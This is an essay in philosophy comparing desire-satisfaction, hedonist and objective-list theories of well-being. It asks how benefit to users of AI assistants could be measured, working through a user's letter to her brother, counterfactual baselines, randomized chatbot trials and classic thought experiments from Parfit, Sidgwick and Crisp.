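# Desire-Satisfaction and Experience Accounts of Well-Being, and How to Measure Benefit to Users of AI Assistants

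## What well-being is and what counts as a benefit

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists in. One view, already discussed in Plato's dialogues, is that a life goes well when it feels good to live. Another, which spread among economists and philosophers in the twentieth century, is that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The two views give much the same answer for most ordinary lives, since people tend to want what pleases them. They give different answers when a benefit is never felt or a desire changes. The difference matters to anyone trying to measure whether something has made people better off, as researchers now try to do for AI assistants.

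The important words in the definition are "for the person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but that leaves open whether it was good for the giver. *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (Heathwood, 2020) also separates welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, from how meaningful that life is.

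Welfare also differs from its causes. As Heathwood points out, house fires make people worse off and clean water makes them better off by bringing about other things (pain, illness, ruined plans) that are bad or good for a person in themselves. A theory of well-being is about what is good or bad for a person in itself. Almost everything a person can buy or download, including an AI assistant, is good for them only as a means.

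### Wanting, getting and feeling

A desire is a state of mind that we recognise by its usual effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself some, find the thought of it pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential, but the most common answer is the disposition to act. Desires vary in strength, and people want some things for their own sake and others only as a means to something else.

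A desire is satisfied when its object has come about. Specifying the object can take some care. If Nora wants to drink a cup of tea soon, neither a cup she leaves undrunk nor one she drinks next year satisfies her desire.

In ordinary speech, "satisfied" can also describe a feeling, which causes much confusion. In the standard philosophical usage, which Heathwood gives in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is satisfied when the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) uses the example of someone who wants to have climbed Everest. If she wrongly believes that she reached the summit, she may feel satisfied for the rest of her life even though her desire is unsatisfied.

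*Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) separates the standard sense of "satisfied" from another, in which we sometimes call a desire satisfied when it has ended in its normal way, as hunger ends with a meal. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat can be eating, and so have what she wants, while the desire stays just as strong. A pill that took away her appetite would end the desire without satisfying it in either sense. From here on, "satisfied desire" means only that the thing wanted has come about.

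A person's experience is what their life is like from the inside, including how pleasant or unpleasant each moment feels. Endorsement is a person's judgement that they approve of something or are glad of it. Retrospective endorsement is endorsement after the event, and it need not match how the event felt, since people can be glad of a year they hated at the time.

### The families of theory

On the desire account, a person's welfare consists in getting what they want, whether or not they feel anything as a result. Frustrated desires are what is bad for them, and stronger desires count for more. Defenders disagree about which desires to include (all of them, or perhaps only those a well-informed person would have), but agree that what is good for someone depends on what that person cares about.

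The experience account holds that welfare consists only in how a person's experiences feel. Its main version is hedonism, which identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of a novel, and pain includes the misery of a bad week. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, but they agree that something that never affects a person's experience cannot make that person's life better or worse.

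A third family, the objective-list theories, holds that some things are good or bad for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) set out the threefold division of theories that most writers still use. It suggests that the list of goods might include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the list of bads might include being deceived or manipulated. Because deception is on the list, the theory easily explains why someone who is deceived but content is badly off. Critics find the theory elitist because it implies that people can benefit from things they neither want nor enjoy. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which people benefit from the listed goods only if they also want or enjoy them. Another is to accept that the theory is elitist but point out that this implies nothing about how to treat people,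 since someone can hold an elitist view of welfare and still oppose all interference with other people's choices. Objective-list theorists must also explain why these items, and no others, are on the list, though desire theorists and hedonists arguably have to give the same explanation for their single item.

### Mira's letter

Mira asks an AI assistant to write a difficult letter to her brother. She gets the letter she wanted, sends it and feels relieved. Six weeks later, she wishes she had written it herself. Did the assistant do her any good?

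An economist who knew only what Mira chose would probably answer yes, because Mira could have written the letter herself, telephoned, or let the matter drop, and she preferred to ask the assistant. Her choice doesn't show how strong the preference was or how long it lasted.

Suppose her phone prompts her several times a day to rate how she feels. Her ratings rise on the evening she sends the letter, stay up for a day or two, and then return to their usual level. A psychologist who had only these ratings would conclude that the help gave her brief relief and no benefit after that. If an interviewer called at six weeks and asked only whether she was glad to have used the assistant, she would say no.

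So one request produces three answers: a benefit of unknown size, a small and temporary benefit, and a mistake. The records can all be accurate, because Mira preferred the assistant, felt better, and now regrets it.

The records conflict partly because each involves a different comparison. When she chose the assistant, she compared it with the other options she had in mind that evening. Her mood ratings compare one hour with another. When she regrets the letter she sent, she compares it with one she imagines having written. We need a definition of benefit to say which comparison matters.

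### Benefit as a comparison

The usual definition is that something benefits a person if they are better off with it than they would have been without it:

benefit = welfare with the thing − welfare without it

A negative result is a harm. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, who argue against it, describe it as the most widely endorsed theory of harm and benefit. The account concerns the overall effect. A rescuer who breaks your leg while saving your life has harmed you in one respect but very probably benefited you on the whole. Similarly, Mira's relief could be a real gain within an episode that left her worse off overall.

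The phrase "without it" in the definition is hard to define precisely. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, describes a party you greatly enjoy. If your host hadn't invited you, someone else would have asked you to a concert you would have enjoyed even more. The definition implies that the host harmed you by inviting you, which few people would accept.

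Carlson then raises a more difficult case. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting the first wins $1,000, and hitting a thin ring around it, too narrow for you to hit on purpose, wins $1,200. Hitting the second board wins $100. Suppose you would have hit the ring if you had not hit the first board, and would have hit nothing if you had not hit the second. Then hitting the first board counts as a harm, because it leaves you $200 worse off than you would otherwise have been, while hitting the second counts as a benefit, because it leaves you $100 better off. Yet nobody has a reason to prefer the second board. The two verdicts cannot guide a choice between the boards because each uses a different baseline.

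*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* tries to repair the definition by judging an act against the alternatives relevant to the question that the situation raises. Carlson doubts that merely adding a "rather than" to the definition would rescue it as a theory of harm and benefit. For measurement, though, it seems enough to name the alternative every time and to compare two options only against the same one. If Mira would otherwise have written a clumsier letter of her own, the assistant may have left her somewhat worse off. If she would otherwise have sent nothing and the quarrel had worsened, the assistant may have helped her a great deal, even if she sincerely wishes she had written the letter herself.

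Mira's regret does not settle the comparison either, because she might also have regretted the alternative. Had she struggled through the letter alone, she might now wish she had asked for help. Parfit makes a similar point about the absence of regret. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. That does not show that reading gave him the better evening, because he might never have regretted going to the party either. A fair comparison must include how Mira would have felt, and what she would have wanted, had she done the other thing.

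Measuring people's well-being before and after they use an assistant doesn't by itself show how much they benefited, because their well-being might have changed anyway. Say Mira rates hers at 4 out of 10 before she uses the assistant and at 7 the next day. If she would have finished the letter herself by midnight and still given a rating of 7, the benefit so far is zero. If she would have lain awake and sunk to 2, the benefit is five points. Someone's welfare can even fall after they receive help that benefited them, if it would have fallen further without the help. According to J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, a before-and-after comparison can be trusted only if the programme was the only thing that influenced the outcome over the period, which is rarely true over six weeks of anyone's life.

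Nobody ever observes both outcomes in the subtraction for the same person. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates this with a patient called Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new kind of surgery she would have died after one year, but her doctors never learn this.

Random assignment avoids the problem for groups. If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant among two thousand people with difficult letters to write, both groups will include some people whose brother rings first, some who sleep badly, and some who come into money. J-PAL explains that the two groups become more alike as their numbers grow, and that statistical methods can show how likely it is that chance produced the remaining difference. The difference in average welfare between the groups then estimates the average benefit of the assistant, but not the benefit to Mira,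 who may be far from the average.

A trial also measures a chatbot's effect only relative to what the comparison group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design in which some participants chatted with Replika, an artificial companion app, and others played word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people, in which chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or social health relative to the games. Without the games group, any change over the three weeks could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants in which people in the control conditions also used ChatGPT, either by text instead of voice or on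 any topic they liked. That design can show whether one way of using a chatbot is better than another, but not whether people would have been better off without one.

### Theories and measures

Even a perfect trial needs a number for welfare, and the formula does not supply it. A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well for someone. A measure is a procedure that produces a record, such as a list of purchases or a set of mood ratings, from which a researcher estimates how well that life is going. People who hold different theories can use the same record.

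A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He could not measure those directly, so, as Heathwood recounts, he proposed to measure them indirectly through money. He took what someone will pay for a thing as a sign of how much they want it, and how much they want it as a sign of what it will do for their state of mind. Later economists kept using choices and prices as data, but they came to see the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself rather than just a sign of it.

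Pigou's original position was coherent. A measure can be useful without being what welfare consists in, as long as it rises and falls with welfare closely enough for the purpose and its users know roughly where it fails. A hedonist can learn a lot from what people buy, and a desire theorist can learn from Mira's relief, because people usually feel better when they get what they want. The desire theorist can still deny that the relief made the letter good for her.

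The choice of measure can change the result. The Happier Lives Institute pairs hedonism with reports of momentary feeling. It pairs life satisfaction with a version of the desire account that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, usually given on a numerical scale. The two measures give mostly similar results about what is good for people, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than momentary feeling. A researcher asking how much a pay rise benefits someone will therefore get a larger answer by measuring life satisfaction, and more data of either kind will not show which answer is closer to the person's welfare.

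## The case that welfare is getting what one wants

In its simplest form, the desire account is a matter of addition. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls this version simple desire satisfactionism. Each satisfied desire adds its strength and each frustrated desire subtracts it. (One version also multiplies a desire's strength by how long it lasts.) The welfare in a whole life is the total:

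welfare = combined strength of satisfied desires − combined strength of frustrated desires

Suppose that when Mira asks the assistant for help, she wants to make peace with her brother (strength 8), have a quiet evening (2) and manage without help (1). Suppose also that her brother would make peace whichever letter he received. With the assistant, her total is 8 + 2 − 1 = 9. If she had struggled through the letter herself, it would have been 8 − 2 + 1 = 7. On these figures, the assistant benefited her by 2. Her relief would count only if she had also wanted to feel relieved.

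A strong desire need not feel strong. Heathwood describes a midday walk that he wanted to take more than most other things he could have done then, though the desire had no particular feel. He ties a desire's strength to the person's preferences, and treats what they would pay as a very imperfect guide to it. But a ranking of preferences can show only that Mira wants peace with her brother more than a quiet evening, not that she wants it four times as much. Adding up desire satisfaction requires knowing how much she wants each. Economists have liked the desire account partly because choices seem to make desires measurable. Choices can give the order of a person's desires, but it is much less clear that they can measure how strong each one is.

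The sum also includes desires that are satisfied without the person ever knowing and desires the person later gave up. Many philosophers would exclude one or both, and Heathwood prefers a version in which a satisfied desire counts only if the person believes it is satisfied.

### Why start from what people want

A nun and a racing driver can both have excellent lives. Desire theorists can easily explain this, because each woman has the life she wants. Philosophers who think one kind of life is best, such as a life of contemplation, find it hard to explain how both lives can be excellent.

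The account also fits some choices that look perverse if only pleasantness matters. Parfit recounts that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric but confused. It seems presumptuous to insist that he picked the worse option for himself. Since Freud was choosing between two states of mind, the example suggests that preference matters more than pleasantness, but not that desires about the outside world matter too.

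Desire theories are also attractive because it seems strange to say that something benefits a person who will never care about it at all. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, holds that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Objective-list theorists will object that friendship and knowledge are good for everyone. Heathwood replies that nearly everyone wants them, which would explain why they look like universal goods. If someone has no interest in friends, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that having some would do that person no good. This seems right for a contented hermit, but it is less obvious for a child with no interest in learning to read. In the child's case, a desire theorist has to point to the things the child will later want and be unable to get without reading.

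If Mira's good depends on what she wants, anyone who overrules her for her own sake has to show that she has misjudged the means, or that her choice will keep her from getting something she wants more. Pointing to a list of good things isn't enough. Hedonists can oppose meddling too, for instance because people usually know best what they will enjoy, but they treat a person's wishes only as evidence about what is good for her. The desire account does allow some interference. For example, stopping a thirsty walker from drinking out of a polluted river may get him more of what he wants.

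### Which desires to include

Almost all desire theorists leave out desires for things wanted only as a means to something else. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has to cancel the trip, and the snow does her no good. Mira's sum likewise did not include the letter itself, because she wanted it for the sake of peace with her brother. But this restriction may exclude too much. A father who hopes for top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

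People also want things because they misjudge them. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick objected to Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. He pointed out that people drink champagne they know will disagree with them, and take revenge when their true interest lies in reconciliation. They foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance, and what they want may turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". Sidgwick therefore considered a corrected version, in which a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. This version includes every course because people may not regret a bad choice. Some conduct changes people's desires for the worse, and a man may live "the life of a contented pig" without ever minding.

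Richard Brandt later defended a theory of this kind. He counted only "rational desires", roughly those a person would have after full exposure to the available information, with all of it vividly in mind. Sidgwick thought it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what they would want if their desires were also in harmony with reason. Parfit explains that this added condition is meant to exclude the irrational desires of people who know all the facts. But a theorist who adds it needs an account of what people have reason to want, and such an account comes close to an objective list.

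What a fully informed person would want may not be good for the actual, uninformed one. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that a better-educated Griffin might want caviar, but giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Railton's remedy is to ask what the informed person would want for their actual, uninformed self. The educated Griffin might love caviar and still advise against serving it to the present one. But the informed self also needs good will, and Heathwood imagines one who finds the actual person's ignorance pathetic and wishes them ill. Stipulating that the informed self wants what is good for the actual person would make the theory circular, since a theory of welfare is supposed to explain what is good for a person.

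Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised a deeper worry in the 1990s. To compare all the lives she might lead, Mira would need to know what each is like from the inside. But knowing one life that well might prevent her from experiencing another as someone who had known only that life would. If she could absorb all this knowledge, she might end up with a different character and love different things, and it is unclear why that changed person's wishes should settle what is good for Mira. Rosati notes that hypnosis or religious indoctrination can make people care about things that do not suit them, and enough information might do the same.

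Railton's version answers part of this, because the adviser's own tastes no longer matter directly. But the adviser still has to decide what to care about on Mira's behalf, and a stranger's priorities could influence that decision. A more modest reply is to correct only the mistakes that bear on the choice at hand. The thirsty walker needs to know that the river is polluted, and learning this won't make him a different person. This approach works for simple errors, but less well for a decision such as whether to have children, where much of what people don't know is what it would be like.

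### Desires that are bad for the person who has them

The simple desire theory counts every satisfied desire as good for the person, but people want some things that are bad for them. Some philosophers respond by appealing to what a better-informed version of the person would want. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) answers the objection without this appeal, arguing that something can be good in itself and still bad for a person all things considered, once we include its effects.

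Suppose drinking from the river satisfies a thirst of strength 5, and the illness that follows frustrates desires with a combined strength of 40. Drinking then scores 5 − 40 = −35. Waiting until he is back at camp frustrates only the walker's thirst, so it scores −5. The drink was therefore worse for him by 30, even though quenching his thirst was good in itself. In support of this second point, Heathwood compares two stretches of life that both end before the illness begins, and the one with the drink looks better.

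The same reasoning applies to a man who knows he needs a dentist but is too afraid to go. If he stays away, he will frustrate his later desires to eat what he likes and be free of toothache, so going can satisfy his desires better overall. The simple theory handles this case better than the informed one, because more information would not help him.

Self-destructive desires are a harder case for the theory. Heathwood discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he wants to be badly off, and who takes a boring, arduous and insignificant job. The theory seems to imply that he is doing well, because he is getting what he wants. Heathwood replies that being bored is partly a matter of wanting to be doing something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires, which outweigh the one that is satisfied. If the frustrated desires count for −30 and the satisfied one for +10,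 his total is −20, so he is badly off, as he wanted to be.

If the man's other frustrations total only −6, the calculation leads to a contradiction. If his wish to be badly off came true, his total would be +4, so he would not be badly off and the wish would not have come true. If it did not come true, his total would be −16, so he would be badly off and the wish would have come true. Heathwood answers that every theory of welfare faces such paradoxes, because a person could want none of their desires to be satisfied, whatever welfare is. He is right, but the paradox is a bigger problem for the desire theorist. A hedonist who doesn't define pleasure in terms of desire may be unable to say whether the man's wish came true, but can still say how well he is doing.

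Some odd desires don't conflict with anything else the person wants. John Rawls imagined a man who wants only to count blades of grass, and Parfit adds that the man could have done important work in applied mathematics instead. Heathwood would accept that such a life can go well for the man, and suggests that lives of this sort bother us because they rank low on other scales, such as achievement or dignity. Anyone who can't accept that such a life can go well for him has reason to reject the informed version too, since the man may know exactly what mathematics he is giving up.

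### Adding up desires or asking about the whole life

Heathwood's defence works only when a bad desire frustrates enough other desires. Parfit devised a case in which the bad desire doesn't frustrate enough others. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. The rest of your day will go on as before. You would prefer not to be an addict, but the preference is fairly weak, because you dislike only the idea and the minor nuisance of carrying the drug around.

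With invented strengths, a typical day looks like this:

| Desire | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else you want that day | +20 | +20 |
| Not to be an addict (strength 2) | +2 | −2 |
| This morning's injection (strength 9) | no such desire | +9 |
| Total | 22 | 27 |

If we add up your single desires, addiction makes you better off by 5 a day, or 1,825 over a year. But if we ask which of the two lives you prefer as a whole, you choose the one without the drug, both before the first injection and ever afterwards. The daily gain is the strength of the craving minus twice the strength of the wish not to be addicted, so with a craving of 9, the two methods agree only if that wish is stronger than 4.5.

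Parfit concludes that a desire account should count only global desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The morning cravings in the addiction case then don't count separately, because you have already taken them into account in forming your global preference. He supports this with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a dull one 1, the dull life has the greater total after 5,000 years, though most people would still prefer the fifty. This is a problem for anyone who adds up goods over a lifetime, including hedonists. The addiction case more directly challenges adding up desires.

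One way to keep the addition is to ignore desires that people would rather not have. Parfit objects that someone in agony wants very strongly not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that the agony was not bad for them.

Heathwood suggests a better repair, counting a desire only if its object truly appeals to the person. The addict seems merely disposed to seek the drug, so the 9 points for the injection are removed. The day with the drug then comes to 18 and the day without it to 22, which agrees with the global preference. But this repair makes welfare harder to measure by choices, because reaching for the drug every morning looks the same from outside whether or not the drug appeals to the addict.

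Introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love creates a desire and satisfies it, and this seems to benefit them. So the problem in the case doesn't seem to be that a desire is created just so that it can be satisfied. The true-appeal version can explain the difference between the two.

Global theories have trouble explaining self-sacrifice. Mark Overvold described a father of modest means who gives up his life so that his insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. He knows all the facts and prefers the life in which he dies early. If the life someone prefers is automatically the best one for him, this father has sacrificed nothing. Heathwood shows that adding up desires avoids this result, because the longer life would have contained far more satisfied desires, even if knowing this does not change the father's preference. A global theorist can reply by counting only preferences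 about one's own life. But a wish to be a good parent is partly about one's own life and partly about the children, and it is hard to say how much of it to exclude.

### Letting people judge their own lives

Some philosophers have proposed that welfare consists in life satisfaction. L. W. Sumner, perhaps the leading defender of this view, treats a person's own judgment of her life as authoritative, provided she is well informed and nobody has manipulated her. A painter who is poor and miserable may still judge that her life is going better than it would if she became an accountant. The view is attractive because it seems wrong to tell her that she is mistaken.

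*Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020), which also circulates as *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the life satisfaction theory is the same as the global desire theory. Plant sees no way for people to evaluate their lives overall except by comparing how their lives are going with how they want them to go. Dan Haybron had distinguished the two theories by saying that life satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas a satisfied desire is a state of the world. Plant replies that each theory comes in both forms. Some desire theorists require only that people believe they have what they want, and Sumner, a life satisfaction theorist, denies that satisfaction based on false information counts.

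After merging the theories, Plant argues that they fail together. If your own judgement settles how well your life is going, you can make it go as well as possible just by judging that it is going perfectly. Plant calls this automaximisation. Sumner's conditions don't prevent it, since you could be well informed that Paris is the capital of France and decide to be completely satisfied with your life for that reason. A government that accepted the theory might stop trying to make people richer and instead encourage them to rate their lives more highly.

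This is a strong objection to life satisfaction theories, but it also casts doubt on the merger. Plant invites anyone who thinks the theories differ to find an objection that applies to only one of them, and automaximisation seems to be one. Suppose the painter wants above all a life in which her work finds an audience. She can become satisfied with her life by deciding that it is perfect, but that won't bring anyone to the gallery or stop her wanting them to come, so her global desire remains frustrated. Plant makes the same point about a desire to go on holiday to Tahiti, and it seems to hold for a desire about a whole life too.

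The other objection does apply to both theories. A dog can be in pain and want it to stop, but it presumably has no view about its life as a whole. If welfare depended only on such views, nothing could be good or bad for the dog, which is very hard to believe. We might ask instead what the dog would think of its life if it could judge it, but this raises a more extreme version of the problem with informed selves. Plant replies that an animal clever enough to judge its life would no longer be the same dog.

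The case of the dog shows that global desires can't be all that counts, though they might still count for more than other desires. Heathwood notes that a theorist can give them extra weight within the sum. If the wish not to be an addict counts three times, the day without the drug comes to 20 + 6 = 26 and the day with it to 20 − 6 + 9 = 23. The day without the drug is then better, which is the verdict most people want. But a craving of strength 13 would reverse the verdict again, and there is no basis in the theory for setting the multiplier at three.

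## The case that welfare is how one's life feels

A hedonist needs no multiplier to explain why Parfit's addict gains nothing from the morning injection. The injection gives no pleasure, so it does nothing for the addict's welfare, and the nuisance of carrying the drug around makes the addict's life slightly worse. In the simplest version of hedonism, which Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, describes, pleasure and displeasure count for more the more intense they are and the longer they last. If we can put numbers on intensity, then:

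welfare = total (intensity × duration) of pleasant experiences − total (intensity × duration) of unpleasant ones

Suppose we rate Mira's feelings from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. With the assistant, she has four calm hours at 3, ten hours of mild relief the next day at 1, and half an hour of regret six weeks later at −2. Her total is 12 + 10 − 1 = 21. If she had written the letter alone, she would have had four miserable hours at −2 and then ten hours of pride at 3, for a total of −8 + 30 = 22. On these invented figures, the assistant left her 1 point worse off, even though her evening was better. On this view, her regret matters only because it feels bad, and her judgement that she should have written the letter herself does not count separately.

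"Displeasure" covers more than pain. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, points out that nausea, depression and an itch you can't scratch are bad for people without being painful as such. Hedonists also don't have to favour bodily pleasures or the present moment. Someone who works long, miserable hours to pay for an early retirement of peaceful contemplation may be doing very well by hedonist standards. Hedonism about welfare is also compatible with people being motivated by many things besides pleasure.

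### Why feeling might be all that matters

A headache is bad for the person who has it, and the obvious explanation is that it hurts. A desire theorist could say instead that it is bad because the person wants it to stop. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks this reverses the explanation, since we want headaches to stop because they hurt. Gregory adds that it is very hard to think of a time when your life was going badly but you felt great. The headache example shows that feelings matter, but it doesn't show that only feelings matter.

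Hedonists also appeal to the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects their experience. Gregory imagines having a brother who has moved to Australia and cannot be reached. In a single day the brother enjoys a party, breaks his arm, learns that he is dying, and then learns that doctors can cure him. If the brother's fortunes counted towards Gregory's welfare, that day's events would have benefited and harmed Gregory several times without his noticing, which seems incredible.

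One might accept that every benefit must involve pleasure but insist that some benefits also require something else, such as real fame. Bramble argues that this compromise violates the experience requirement, because it implies that someone who lost their fame without finding out would be worse off, though their experience would be exactly the same. So anyone who fully accepts the requirement is pushed towards a view close to hedonism. But Gregory notes that the requirement is itself so close to hedonism that it may persuade only people who were already sympathetic to hedonism.

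Roger Crisp argues for this view without starting from the requirement. His *Hedonism Reconsidered*, a 2003 workshop draft, describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, has all the virtues and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. Perhaps she acts from duty, or because she believes these things are good. Crisp doubts that this life is of any value to her. Hedonists can similarly say that Freud, who refused painkillers, probably took some pleasure in knowing that he could go on working, and that if he took none, his choice looks foolish.

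Many people will agree that the novelist's life is bleak, but this supports hedonism less than it appears to. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Parfit suggests that knowledge and love are worthless to a person without pleasure, and that pleasure in many other things is worthless too. A good life would then need both pleasure and things like knowledge and love to take pleasure in. Crisp asks why appreciating a novel couldn't add something by itself, if it adds something alongside the enjoyment. But many things are valuable only in combination. Salt, for example, improves a soup but isn't worth eating alone.

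Crisp also tries to explain why achievement seems good in itself. Early human groups probably rewarded successful hunters with food and esteem, so people learned to prize success. Prizing achievement is also useful, because people who pursue it for its own sake often enjoy both the pursuit and the result. Crisp admits that evolution shaped our pleasures as well, but thinks their value depends less on other people's opinions. A hedonist can use this account to explain the appeal of achievement, but explaining where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false.

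### What makes an experience pleasant

Sunbathing on a quiet beach and drinking a cold beer on a hot day are both pleasant, but they feel very different. Hedonists disagree about what makes them both pleasures, and some of their answers make hedonism very similar to the desire account.

G. E. Moore and many others assumed that pleasure is a single special sensation, which sunshine and beer both cause. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, replies that there is no such feeling, which is known as the heterogeneity objection. Bramble, who defended the single feeling in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (2013), answers that people are poor judges of their own experience. You might stop noticing a refrigerator's whine, and realise only when it stops that it had been spoiling your afternoon. If people can miss that much unpleasantness, they might also miss a feeling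 that all pleasures share. This weakens the objection but gives us no positive reason to think the feeling exists.

Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness may be more like the volume of a sound. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound different, but we can still rank them by loudness. In a 2003 version of the paper later published as *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), Crisp was not persuaded, because we can hear that two sounds are equally loud but can't find a common quality in pleasant experiences. The published paper nevertheless defends the traditional view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. Crisp's book of the same year compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue look very different, but both are ways of being coloured. Likewise, the drowsy warmth of sunbathing is one way for an experience to be enjoyable.

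Heathwood, in a review of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, objects that the comparison with colour doesn't explain why some experiences are enjoyable. It is reasonable to ask why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones are not, but nobody needs an explanation of why red is a colour. Heathwood also imagines a professional wine taster who, by the hundredth taste, gets no pleasure from the wine but can still classify it correctly, so its taste seems not to have changed. Crisp could reply that the flavour is only part of the taster's experience, and that the whole experience has lost its pleasant tone. Heathwood thinks it desperate to insist that the sensation always changes in such cases, but this seems less desperate if the tone belongs to the whole experience rather than the flavour.

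Feldman is a hedonist too, but treats pleasure as an attitude. A sensation is a pleasure because the person who has it takes pleasure in it. People can also take pleasure in facts, such as the house being quiet, without any particular sensation. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* explains that on this theory the attitude has value, and sensory pleasures have none of their own. In *The Nature of Pleasure*, Mason (2007) finds it implausible that pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that the attitude itself has a feel. Without a change like this, Feldman's hedonism is not the view that welfare is how one's life feels.

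Preference hedonists say that the attitude is a desire. On their theory, an experience is pleasant if the person wants to be having it, for its own sake, while they are having it. For example, Heathwood once craved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but they were far too sweet and gave him no pleasure because his desire vanished as soon as he tasted them. An unexpected shoulder massage did please him, because he wanted the sensations once they began. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) explains that the desire must also be for the sensation itself. You might want to feel rubbing alcohol sting a cut because the sting shows that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting a pleasure.

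Preference hedonism easily explains what sunbathing and beer have in common. It also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting a feeling is the opposite of wanting not to have it. Heathwood points out that if pleasure and pain were just two sensations, like a note on a piano and a different note on a banjo, it would be a mystery why they were opposites.

The drawback of preference hedonism is that it makes an experience account depend on desire. If wanting an experience helps to make it good for you, why doesn't wanting a friendship make the friendship good for you? In the 2003 draft, which accepted preference hedonism, Crisp answered that a pleasure is good because it is both an experience and wanted. This is consistent, but it relies on the prior belief that only experience matters. Bramble argues that preference hedonism conflicts with that belief. If you have a neutral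 sensation and begin to want it, the theory implies that it becomes a pleasure and you become better off, even if nothing feels different. If the wanting has its own feeling, then pleasures may share a common feeling after all.

Heathwood accepts the dependence. He thinks that taking pleasure in something just is wanting it for its own sake and believing that you have it. On this view, his preferred version of the desire account, which also requires this belief, is a form of hedonism.

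*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) reverses the direction of explanation, using feelings to explain why attitudes matter. In Pallies's example, two violinists play at a party, and both would prefer the guests to listen. Newbie expects to be ignored and would be delighted by their attention. Diva takes attention for granted and would be miserable without it. Pallies concludes that Newbie has much to gain and Diva has much to lose, which we could not tell from the preference they share. But Pallies also holds that the guests' attention is good for Newbie even if she never notices it, so the view is not hedonism. Someone who thinks welfare is only how a life feels would probably do better to follow Bramble or Crisp's later work, and accept that the pleasant feeling is hard to identify.

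### Pigs, oysters and Jane Austen

Critics have long called hedonism a philosophy fit for swine, because a contented pig might have more pleasure than Socrates. Jeremy Bentham accepted that poetry is no better than pushpin, a simple game, if the two give equal pleasure. John Stuart Mill instead argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. On his test, one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other.

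Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher in quality than others faces a dilemma. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, they differ from the lower ones only in quantity. If they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure makes a life go well.

Crisp illustrated the problem with a story about a soul waiting to be born. An angel lets it choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will be cheerful and successful, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster's only pleasure is mild, like "floating very drunk in a warm bath", but its life can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn contains 1,000 units of pleasure and a year as the oyster contains 1, the oyster's life becomes the better one after 77,000 years. Parfit's choice between fifty superb years and an endless dull life raises the same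 difficulty.

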